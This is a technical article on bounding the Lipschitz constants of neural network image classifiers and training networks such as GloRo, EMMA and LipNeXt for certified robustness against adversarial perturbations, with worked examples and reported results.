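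They attribute the gap partly to mismatched directions between layers, as in the hand-worked network, and partly to ReLUs and max pooling, which tend to bring two inputs closer together. To test the effect of the ReLUs, they compared the outputs for a million random pairs of photographs. The largest stretch was 0.0073, rising to 0.091 when they replaced the ReLUs with functions that pass everything on. Both numbers are far below 1.44 because different photographs are far apart, and AlexNet stretches distances strongly only for very small steps in particular directions.

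The same calculation for GoogLeNet multiplies 21 factors, all between 2.2 and 7.7, and gives 9.7 trillion.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

For each combination of ReLU states that some input can produce, the network acts as a linear map, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these maps. Scaman and Virmaux showed that computing this constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

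The hardness proof uses a network that adds up the outputs of its hidden neurons. Its gradient at any input is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are switched on there. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every on-off combination occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of them. Finding that subset means maximizing a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. With 30 neurons there are about a billion subsets. The product bound avoids this search by taking the worst case of each layer separately.

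### Tightening the bound with semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed LipSDP, a method between these extremes. It considers all the layers together but replaces each ReLU with a simple inequality. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δa in the same direction and by no more than Δz. Therefore Δa(Δz − Δa) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, suppose we can find a number ρ and non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

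‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² − 2 Σ λᵢ Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ)

for every Δx and every Δa. The sum is never negative for the real network, so ‖Δf‖ is at most √ρ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The requirement is that a certain matrix, whose entries depend linearly on ρ and the λᵢ, has no negative eigenvalues. Minimizing ρ under a condition of this kind is a semidefinite program, for which standard solvers exist. Deeper networks lead to a larger matrix of the same type.

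In the hand-worked network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and w₂ = (1, −2), the multipliers 2 and 8 allow ρ = 8. The bound is then √8, or 2.83, which is the exact Lipschitz constant, and the certified radius rises from 0.894 to the exact distance of 1.414. A variant of LipSDP that needs less computation uses a single multiplier for the whole layer and gives a bound of about 3.42 and a radius of 1.17. Using one multiplier per neuron gives a tighter bound because the multipliers can compensate for differences in scale between neurons, so rescaling individual neurons no longer affects the bound.

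Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third variant, with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, and described it as the most accurate. But the inequality behind it can fail, so only the two simpler variants give a guaranteed bound. The third variant assumes that the difference between two neurons obeys the same rule as a single ReLU, Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0, where Δz is the change in input and Δa is the change in output. Suppose the input of an active neuron rises by 1, while the input of an inactive neuron rises by 2 but stays below zero. Their outputs change by 1 and 0. For the difference between them, Δz is 1 − 2 = −1 and Δa is 1 − 0 = 1, so Δa(Δz − Δa) is −2.

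The main obstacle is computation time, since AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons. With one multiplier per neuron, a hidden layer of 500 neurons took 5 seconds and one of 3,000 neurons took 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled 50,000 neurons, spread over 500 layers, in 12 minutes, but only by cutting the network into pieces of five layers and multiplying the results, which makes the bound looser again at every cut.

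Avant and Morgansen tried LipSDP on a seven-layer digit network in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), applying it separately to the sections between pooling layers. It estimated the Lipschitz constant at 67,000, only slightly below SeqLip's 72,000. LipSDP ran out of memory on their larger networks, including AlexNet.

Later work has reduced the computation required. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the large matrix condition is equivalent to a set of smaller ones. Splitting it this way loses no accuracy and saves more computation as networks get deeper. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

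### Constants that hold only near one input

A certificate for one photograph only needs a constant that covers its neighbourhood, like the largest Jacobian norm within distance R in the two-class case. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version for several classes and any ℓp distance, provided that the scores f have continuous gradients. Let y be the predicted class at x. For any R > 0, the label cannot change within a distance (in the ℓp norm) of

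min { R, min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / G_k(R) }

where G_k(R) is the largest value of ‖∇f_y(z) − ∇f_k(z)‖_q at any point z within distance R of x, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. One may choose whichever R gives the largest result.

By Hölder's inequality, a straight step δ changes the gap between two scores by at most ‖δ‖ times the largest gradient norm of the gap along the step. If the step stays within distance R, that norm is at most G_k(R). G_k(R) doesn't bound the gradient beyond R, so the proof can't guarantee a radius larger than R. Increasing R raises this limit but may also increase G_k(R).

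Suppose a score gap is 3 at x and falls at a rate of 1 per unit of distance up to distance 2, and at a rate of 10 after that. The gap reaches zero at distance 2.1. The global constant is 10, which gives a radius of only 0.3. With R = 2, the local constant is 1 and the radius is min(2, 3/1) = 2, close to the actual distance of 2.1. The theorem requires a smooth bend at distance 2, but this changes the numbers very little. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a good classifier should behave like this, nearly flat around the data and steep only between the classes, so a global constant would mostly reflect the steep places.

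Finding an upper bound on the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood is difficult. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for networks with one hidden layer and got local constants up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. They noted that the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers.

Avant and Morgansen found a method that works on AlexNet. It starts with a ball of radius ε around the photograph and goes through the network layer by layer:

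1. For each neuron, compute the highest value its input can reach anywhere in the ball.
2. If that value is zero or negative, the ReLU always outputs zero, so remove the neuron from the next layer's matrix.
3. Otherwise, multiply the neuron's row of weights by the most that its ReLU can stretch a change. If the neuron's input is −3 at the photograph and can reach 1, the output can rise by 1 while the input rises by 4, so the factor is 1/4.
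4. Compute the spectral norm of the reduced matrix, multiply ε by it, and use the result as the radius of the ball for the next layer.

The product of the reduced norms bounds how much the network can amplify any change of size up to ε to this photograph. The certified radius is the largest ε for which ε times this product is less than the output margin divided by √2.

On one image per network, the method raised the certified radius from 0.00051 to 0.052 for the digit network and from 0.00039 to 0.0042 for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. Avant and Morgansen also report gains of orders of magnitude on AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet network. Computing the bound for a single value of ε took 16 seconds on AlexNet and 52 minutes on VGG-16. The certified radii were still much smaller than the distances at which attacks found adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 network, the closest adversarial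 example was at distance 2.6, about 600 times the improved radius. The local bound also loses its advantage as ε grows, because fewer neurons are certain to stay off and the bound approaches the global one.

### Sampling gradients: CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), by Weng and others, measures the gradient at many nearby points instead of bounding it. The method draws batches of random points within distance R of the input and records the largest gradient norm of the score gap in each batch. It then fits these maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest values of a quantity that has an upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as the local Lipschitz constant. The resulting score, called CLEVER, is the smaller of R and the score gap divided by that constant.

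Sampling can miss the steepest point, and the fitted limit can be lower than the true one. Either error makes the divisor too small and the radius too large. This is more likely in high dimensions. For MNIST images, which have 784 dimensions, the points within R/2 of the centre of a ball of radius R fill only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of its volume. Points drawn uniformly from the ball will in practice never land in that region, even though an adversarial example might.

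Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper also showed that CLEVER scores are too high under gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients carry little information about how to change its label. For example, if the first step of a network rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, the network's outputs are constant between jumps, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sampling gradients then gives an estimate of perfect robustness, even though a small change to the image can push many pixels over a rounding threshold.

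*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply by the method's developers, points out that CLEVER uses the scores from before the softmax, so saturated probabilities don't affect it. It also argues that sampling at many random points will probably get past a region where the gradients are masked only locally. It accepts that layers without useful gradients, such as rounding, remain a problem, and extends the method by using a smooth approximation to compute gradients through them. These answers address particular ways of masking gradients, but they don't turn the estimate into a bound. A network that rounds its input has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its scores jump.

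### Pretrained networks in 2026

The situation for large networks trained in the ordinary way has not changed much. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the numerical bounds on the global constants of standard pretrained networks "vacuous". They therefore try to recognize inputs that somebody has altered and refuse to classify them, rather than prove that the label stays the same.

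The idea follows from the same inequality as the certified radius. Suppose that an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε and changes its label. The gap between the old and new classes first has to fall from the clean image's output margin to zero, and then grow in the other direction to the altered image's output margin. The whole change is at most √2·L·ε, so

output margin of the altered image ≤ √2·L·ε − output margin of x

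Successful adversarial examples must therefore have small output margins, and a detector can reject every input whose margin is below √2·L·ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network and ε = 0.5, this threshold is 0.71. If L were the 2013 product of AlexNet's layer norms, the threshold would be about 560,000, and the detector would reject every photograph.

For pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate. Their detector searches for a change to the incoming image that flips its label and measures how quickly the output margin falls along that change. A second version also finds a nearby point where the margin is highest and measures from there. In tests on a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every adversarial example within the allowed distance, and 62–82% of these examples also met a condition under which the rejection is provably correct.

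This is weaker than a certified radius because checking the condition requires the clean original, which a user who receives only the altered image does not have. The percentage therefore describes only the tested attacks and is no guarantee for a new input. The detectors also reject clean images. At ε = 0.5, the second version rejected 93.6% of them on the standard VGG16, and 32.2% after the network had been trained on adversarial examples. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, a detector for the transformer ViT-B/16 caught every tested attack and rejected only 3.6% of clean images. No global Lipschitz bound could support that result, because standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

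Randomized smoothing certifies robustness without a Lipschitz constant for the original network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them, and takes a majority vote. As Brau and colleagues explain, a clearer majority gives a larger certified radius, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and applies to the voting classifier, not the original network. According to Zhang and colleagues, each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network.

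A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant can raise the certified distance only up to the true distance between the input and the decision boundary. The ResNet-56 described earlier has a decision boundary within 0.07 of its CIFAR-10 image, so even a perfect method could not certify more than 0.07. Brau and colleagues conclude that training itself has to move the boundary away from the data.

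## An MNIST network before and after training for a larger guaranteed radius

Nothing in AlexNet's training kept the product of its layer norms small. To see how much difference training can make, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small digit classifier once with an ordinary loss and once with a loss that rewards a large certified radius. The network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with ReLUs between them.

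After ordinary training, the median certified radius on test images was 0.012. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this covers a change of one brightness step in nine pixels. After training for a larger guaranteed radius, the median was 1.02, about 85 times as large. Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, so for more than half of the test images no attack on a single pixel can succeed.

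### Where the certified radius loses ground

The certified radius falls short of the true distance to the decision boundary for several reasons, which Tsuzuku and colleagues separated by arranging four quantities in a chain. Leaving out the constant factor for several classes, the chain is:

output margin / product bound ≤ output margin / global Lipschitz constant ≤ output margin / local Lipschitz constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation

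The global constant covers all inputs and the local one only the neighbourhood of one image. The ratio of each quantity to the one before it shows how much that step costs:

| Source of the shortfall | Ordinary training | Special training |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product bound instead of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Using the global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Using the local constant instead of the true distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |
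| All three multiplied together | 82 | 1.67 |

Only the first quantity in the chain is a proven bound. To estimate the local constant, Tsuzuku and colleagues added random noise of Euclidean length about 1 to an image, measured the length of the gradient at the noisy image, repeated this 100 times and kept the largest result. They used the largest local constant over all the images as the global constant. They used the DeepFool attack to estimate the smallest adversarial perturbation.

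As with CLEVER, random sampling can miss the steepest place, so the two middle quantities in the chain may be too large, and the 39.9 may overstate how much is lost by using the product bound. The 1.82 could be too high or too low, because DeepFool may also overestimate the smallest perturbation. The overall ratio doesn't depend on the sampled constants. It can only overstate the shortfall, since an attack can't find a perturbation smaller than the true minimum.

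Most of the shortfall in the ordinary network came from multiplying the layer norms. If the estimates are right, an exact global constant would have raised the median radius from 0.012 to about 0.5 without retraining, and exact local constants would have added little.

The special training mainly made the bound tighter. DeepFool's median distance was 0.97 on the ordinary network. On the specially trained network, the attack's distance was typically 1.72 times the certified radius, which suggests a median of about 1.75. The distance to the boundary thus less than doubled, while the shortfall shrank by a factor of nearly 50. Even so, the guaranteed distance after training exceeded the distance at which the attack had fooled the ordinary network.

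A small norm product doesn't always make the bound this tight. For another MNIST network trained with regularization, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed guaranteed local constants and got a mean certified radius 6.14 times as large as the product bound gave.

The comparison with other methods depends on the distance measure. In ℓ∞ distance, the median radius of 1.02 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. Kolter and Wong had trained the same network with a slower method designed for ℓ∞ distance, and certified robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images. But that guarantee implies a Euclidean radius of 0.1, about a tenth of the median radius that Tsuzuku and colleagues reached.

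### Lipschitz-margin training

The special procedure is called Lipschitz-margin training. An image has a certified radius of at least c if its true class leads every other class by √2·c·L, where L is the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The procedure builds this required lead into the loss:

1. Compute the scores for a batch of training images.
2. Compute L from the current weights.
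3. Add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class.
4. Apply the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the true class, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The hand-worked network with two outputs had scores of 6 and 2 and a product bound of 4. For c = 0.5, step 3 adds 2.83 to the wrong class's score and reduces the lead from 4 to 1.17. The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.27, so training keeps adjusting the weights for this image even though the network already gives the true class a probability of 98%. For c = 1, the wrong class gains 5.66 and overtakes the true one, because c exceeds the certified radius of 0.707.

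Training can reduce this loss by increasing the lead or by reducing L, and the gradient accounts for both. *LiST* (2026), a method for training robust networks, describes the same trade-off, in which a large certified radius requires both large margins and a small L. In a network without biases, scaling up the weights does not change the certified radius and only increases the shortfall of an image that misses the target.

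Computing L adds little computation to training, about as much as one more image per batch according to Tsuzuku and colleagues. Each update needs only one step of power iteration per layer, starting from the previous vector, because the weights change little between updates. The estimate of L may be slightly too small during training, but this is harmless as long as the final certificates use a true upper bound.

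Two adjustments make the training more stable. The target c starts small and rises to its full value over the first five passes through the data. For images that fall short of the target, the procedure also reduces the amount it adds, so that the closest rival only ties with the true class. It adds nothing if the network misclassifies the image.

The choice of c also limits accuracy. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same scores, which makes it perfectly robust but unable to tell digits apart.

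### Why limiting the norms alone does less

Several earlier methods penalize large weights or norms without considering the output margin. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, spectral norm regularization penalizes each layer's largest singular value, and Parseval networks push all the singular values towards 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared these methods with their own on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using a residual network with 16 layers. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly under an attack of limited Euclidean size:

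| Size of attack | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularization | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Under attacks of size 0.5, the network classified more than twice as many images correctly with Lipschitz-margin training as with any of the other methods. This training also roughly doubled the error rate on unaltered images, from 1.7% to 3.6%. The accuracies measured under attack are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

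Part of the difference came from the network's batch normalization layers, which can undo a limit on the weights. The Parseval and spectral methods left these layers out of their calculations, while Lipschitz-margin training included them in L.

Even a correct penalty on L can be reduced without making the network more robust, because shrinking all the scores lowers L and the output margins together and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Parseval networks have the further drawback that pushing all singular values towards 1 prevents a layer from suppressing features irrelevant to the label, and an attacker may be able to exploit those features.

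The guarantees on this larger network remained weak. The median certified radius was about 0.029, yet the attack failed on most images at size 0.5, about 17 times that distance. With a changed architecture and a larger c, the median rose above 0.08, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 86%.

### GloRo's abstain class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, moved certification into the network's output. Their network, GloRo, has one extra class that means "not certified at radius ε". If j is the predicted class, the score of the extra class is

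the largest value of f_i + ε·K_ji over all rivals i

where K_ji is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the scores of j and i. This is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to j, after a change of size ε. If class j still scores higher than this, no change of that size can alter the label. Otherwise the network abstains.

Training treats the abstain class as a label that is never correct and uses standard cross-entropy. Unlike Lipschitz-margin training, this method doesn't change the scores of classes that aren't close competitors. It also uses the tighter version of the bound, which has a separate constant for each pair of classes.

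On MNIST at radius 1.58, GloRo reached a certified robust accuracy of 62.8%, against 47.9% for the best earlier deterministic method in the comparison (one whose guarantees hold with certainty) and 0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), it reached 58.4%, against 51.3%. Randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are probabilistic, reached 59.1% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. But it took more than ten hours to certify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while GloRo took 0.4 seconds. Brau and colleagues report that GloRo's published code has flaws that can invalidate its certificates, but these don't affect the argument behind the formula.

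GloRo uses only global constants, although local ones can be much smaller. Global constants are enough in principle. Leino and colleagues proved that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε for one classifier, then some other classifier certifies the same points, with the same labels, using a global constant. In the two-class case, certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their safe neighbourhoods would overlap. The new classifier gives each location the label of its nearest certified point, so every certified point is more than ε from the new decision boundary. Its score is the distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has slope 1 everywhere, so the global constant certifies every point.

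The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that multiplying its layer norms would give its small constant. In practice, training against the product bound made it fairly tight. A search for the steepest place in the GloRo networks found slopes of 83% of the bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the CIFAR-10 bound could shrink to the slope the search found, certified robust accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%.

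### EMMA: several rivals at once

The GloRo loss focuses on the closest rival class. When training lowers that class's score, another class may become the closest rival, and progress on one boundary can undo earlier progress on the other. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) compares this to "whack-a-mole". During the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it changed for about 10%.

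Their loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), raises every rival's score by its own amount:

loss = −log( exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢ·K_yi) )

Here y is the true class and εᵢ is the network's current certified radius against rival class i, clipped to between 0 and the target ε. A rival that is still too close therefore gets the same score as the true class. The gradient calculation treats εᵢ as a constant, since otherwise fᵢ would cancel out and training could no longer lower that rival's score.

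For example, suppose that the true class scores 6, three rivals score 5, 4.5 and 1, and certification at the target radius requires a lead of 2 over each of them. The last three columns show how strongly each loss pushes down each rival's score (the size of the gradient):

| Loss | Rival scores in the loss | Push on rival at 5 | Push on rival at 4.5 | Push on rival at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 5, 4.5, 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
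| Lipschitz-margin training, without the adjustments | 7, 6.5, 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| GloRo | 5, 4.5, 1 and abstain at 7 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| EMMA | 6, 6, 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.016 |

GloRo acts almost entirely on the closest rival class, although the next one is only half a point behind. EMMA acts equally on both. Lipschitz-margin training also acts on both, but it requires the full lead from the start. Hu and colleagues found that a fixed requirement like this restricts the network too much. Training then has to use a smaller radius or less varied images, and the final results are worse.

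The gains from EMMA were modest and grew with the number of classes. Compared with a version of GloRo's loss that weighs accuracy and robustness separately, EMMA raised the certified robust accuracy of a residual network with linear blocks by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and more than 1 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.8% to 54.2%.

### Maximizing the radius directly

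The losses above act on the scores. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, instead added the certified radius to the training objective. For a correctly classified image, this radius is the smallest value of (z_y − z_i)/L_yi over all rival classes i, where y is the correct class, the z are the scores, and L_yi bounds the Lipschitz constant of z_y − z_i. The penalty decreases as the radius grows, so training pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

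The minimum depends on only one rival at a time, so they replaced it with a smooth version:

−(1/t) · log Σᵢ exp(−t·(z_y − z_i)/L_yi)

This depends on every rival class. It never exceeds the true minimum, so it is still a valid lower bound on the input margin. With K classes, it is below the true minimum by at most log(K − 1)/t, which is 0.11 for ten classes and t = 20.

A loose Lipschitz bound would make this penalty restrict the network more than necessary, so they also developed a tighter one, LipLT. It splits each ReLU into the linear function x/2 and a remainder whose slope is always between −1/2 and 1/2. This lets us combine the linear parts of neighbouring layers into one matrix before taking its norm. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound is the average of the norm of the combined matrix and the product of the separate norms. In the hand-worked network with one output, these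 are 2.83 and 4.47, so LipLT gives 3.65. The certified radius rises from 0.894 to 1.096, while the exact distance is 1.414.

On the MNIST network trained this way, LipLT reduced the average constant for a pair of classes from 266 to 64. At radius 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images, while certified robust accuracy with LipLT was 63.4%. So training against one bound doesn't guarantee that another bound will be useful on the same network.

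Fazlyab and colleagues compare this result with 50.1% for a GloRo network with ReLUs, but GloRo had already reached 62.8% with MinMax, an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new method reached 18.0%, below GloRo's 22.4%.

### Deciding which images receive margin

Brau and colleagues describe such losses as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". The distance between images limits this budget. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score f, whose slope is at most L. If it gives images u and v different labels, their scores have opposite signs, so |f(u)| + |f(v)| = |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖. Dividing by L, the two certified radii add up to at most the distance between the images. If the images are 1 apart, each can have a radius of 0.5, or one can have 0.8 and the other 0.2.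 Without a limit on the slope, both output margins could grow indefinitely, but the images' distances to the boundary would still be limited by the same total.

At the small radii in common use, images are usually far enough apart that this limit doesn't matter. Hu and colleagues note that, for many standard datasets, a classifier could in principle be correct and robust on every image. They suspect that the networks lack capacity, because a network needs far more parameters to keep its boundary midway between all the differently labelled images, and its slope gentle everywhere, than it needs merely to separate them. A network that cannot do this everywhere has to give up margin on some images to gain it on others.

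Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, support this with a theorem that the less flexible a family of networks is, the higher the average margin loss must remain. They measure flexibility by how well the networks can fit random labels, and bound it by the Lipschitz constant times the average length of the inputs, divided by the target margin. This bound is too loose for the theorem to be useful for images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and if their typical size is 0.5, its length is about 28. If the Lipschitz constant and the target margin are both 1, the bound on flexibility is also about 28, but the theorem is informative only when the bound is below 0.5.

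Their experiments are better evidence. An earlier method, certificate regularization, subtracts a multiple of the output margin from the loss of every correctly classified image, so an image that is already safe earns as much for extra margin as one that is barely correct. The logit-annealing loss does the opposite:

loss = −T·(1 − p)^β · log p

Here p is the probability of the true class, computed after a fixed offset is subtracted from that class's score and all the scores are divided by the temperature T. The offset has the same effect as the addition in Lipschitz-margin training, but it can stay constant because the Lipschitz constant of these networks is fixed. The factor (1 − p)^β is new, and it reduces the loss for images with a large margin. With β = 2, it reduces the loss to 25% at p = 0.5 and to 1% at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on images whose margins are still small.

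Lai and colleagues compared the certified radii that three losses produced on CIFAR-100:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

Certificate regularization raised the median radius but also spread the radii out, with a longer tail of very large radii. Logit annealing gave a higher median with less spread. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised the certified robust accuracy of an existing network from 35.3% to 36.6% at radius 36/255, and from 16.9% to 18.7% at radius 108/255. On CIFAR-10, the largest network in the study gained 0.4 points at the smaller radius and lost 0.5 at the larger one, as expected if margin had moved from the safest images to the others.

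## LipNeXt: a billion-parameter network in which no layer stretches distances

Lipschitz-margin training and the losses that followed it mostly let a network's Lipschitz bound vary and push it down during training. Another approach is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. The product bound is then at most 1 regardless of how training goes, and an image's certified radius is its output margin divided by √2.

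*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters. The largest earlier network in its ImageNet comparison had 86 million. Its design depends on matrices and activation functions that preserve lengths.

### Why orthogonal matrices keep the bound tight

Limiting every spectral norm to 1 makes the certificate valid, but the certificate can be very loose. Take two layers with matrices diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1). Each has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they halve every step because, as in the hand-worked network, their worst cases are in different directions. Five such pairs in a row shrink every step by a factor of 32, while the product bound stays at 1. The output margins shrink with the steps, so the certified radius is 32 times smaller than it could be.

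Orthogonal matrices remove this mismatch. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. All its singular values equal 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. Every step in the input reaches the next layer at full length, and some step leads to that layer's worst-case direction. A stack of orthogonal matrices therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the same as the product bound.

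Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that this restriction doesn't always limit what a network can compute. If a network with one output has spectral norms of at most 1 and a slope of 1 almost everywhere, we can replace each of its matrices with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function it computes. The theorem doesn't cover functions that should ignore part of the input, so it doesn't answer the objection that Parseval networks cannot suppress irrelevant features.

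They also measured the benefit by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real and generated MNIST digits. This distance is the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two sets, so a higher estimate means the network used more of its permitted slope. With the same activation function, limiting only the largest singular value gave 1.36, and setting all singular values to 1 gave 2.16.

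### Three ways to keep a matrix orthogonal

An ordinary training step changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, which generally destroys orthogonality. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept the matrices approximately orthogonal during training. Brau and colleagues write their method as a penalty on each matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. But at every update the classification loss also moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, with norms that may be slightly above 1. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.01, the product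 bound would be about 1.37.

Parameterization makes the matrix exactly orthogonal, apart from rounding and truncation errors. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer computes its weights from A = θ − θᵀ, a matrix that changes sign when transposed. Two standard formulas are the matrix exponential and the Cayley transform:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The exponential is orthogonal because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. In two dimensions, A has one free number t, and exp(A) is a rotation by t radians. For convolutions, Singla and Feizi's SOC layer truncates the exponential series, while Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layer applies the second formula separately to each frequency after a Fourier transform. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced along with logit annealing, uses reflections of the form I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. The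 drawback of all these methods is that training must compute the formula in every forward pass and differentiate through it in every backward pass.

LipNeXt instead changes the training step. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and a straight step leaves it. In two dimensions, starting from the identity matrix, a straight step that should rotate by about 0.1 radians raises both singular values to 1.005. A step along the manifold is

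W_new = W · exp(−α · (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2)

where G is the gradient of the loss and α is the learning rate. The matrix inside the exponential changes sign when transposed, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. The stored weights are themselves orthogonal, and the forward pass can use them without any conversion.

### Why ReLU wastes slope

Orthogonal matrices keep the bound tight only if the activation functions between them also preserve lengths. The absolute value |x| shows how ReLU fails. It has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and a ReLU network can compute it as

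|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore half what the true constant would give. Rescaling the layers doesn't change this.

Anil and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the layers avoids this problem. Their theorem applies if every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and every activation function is 1-Lipschitz, acts on each number separately and never decreases as its input rises. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all meet these conditions. If the slope of such a network is 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. In a ReLU network, every neuron that matters has to stay active to preserve the full slope, because an inactive ReLU passes on none of the change in its input, and a ReLU network whose neurons are always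 active is linear.

Trained networks showed the same trade-off. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks whose weights allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was about 8. As they tightened the limit, more of the ReLUs stayed active. In the worst case, about 10% were active for every training image and so added no nonlinearity.

Their remedy, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of any small step that doesn't change their order. With groups of two, this is the MinMax activation that GloRo used. MinMax can compute the absolute value when placed between two layers of norm 1, both with weights (1, −1)/√2. For x = −3, the first layer gives (−2.12, 2.12), sorting puts the larger number first, and the last layer turns (2.12, −2.12) into 3.

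The difference grows in higher dimensions. In another Wasserstein test, the ideal function was a set of cones with slope 1 and the ideal score was 1. With 128 input dimensions and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, MinMax 0.87, and full sorting of the layer 1.00. With 512 dimensions, ReLU fell to 0.46 and MinMax to 0.72, while full sorting stayed at 1.00. However, full sorting is often harder to train than MinMax.

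### Are Lipschitz bounds too weak?

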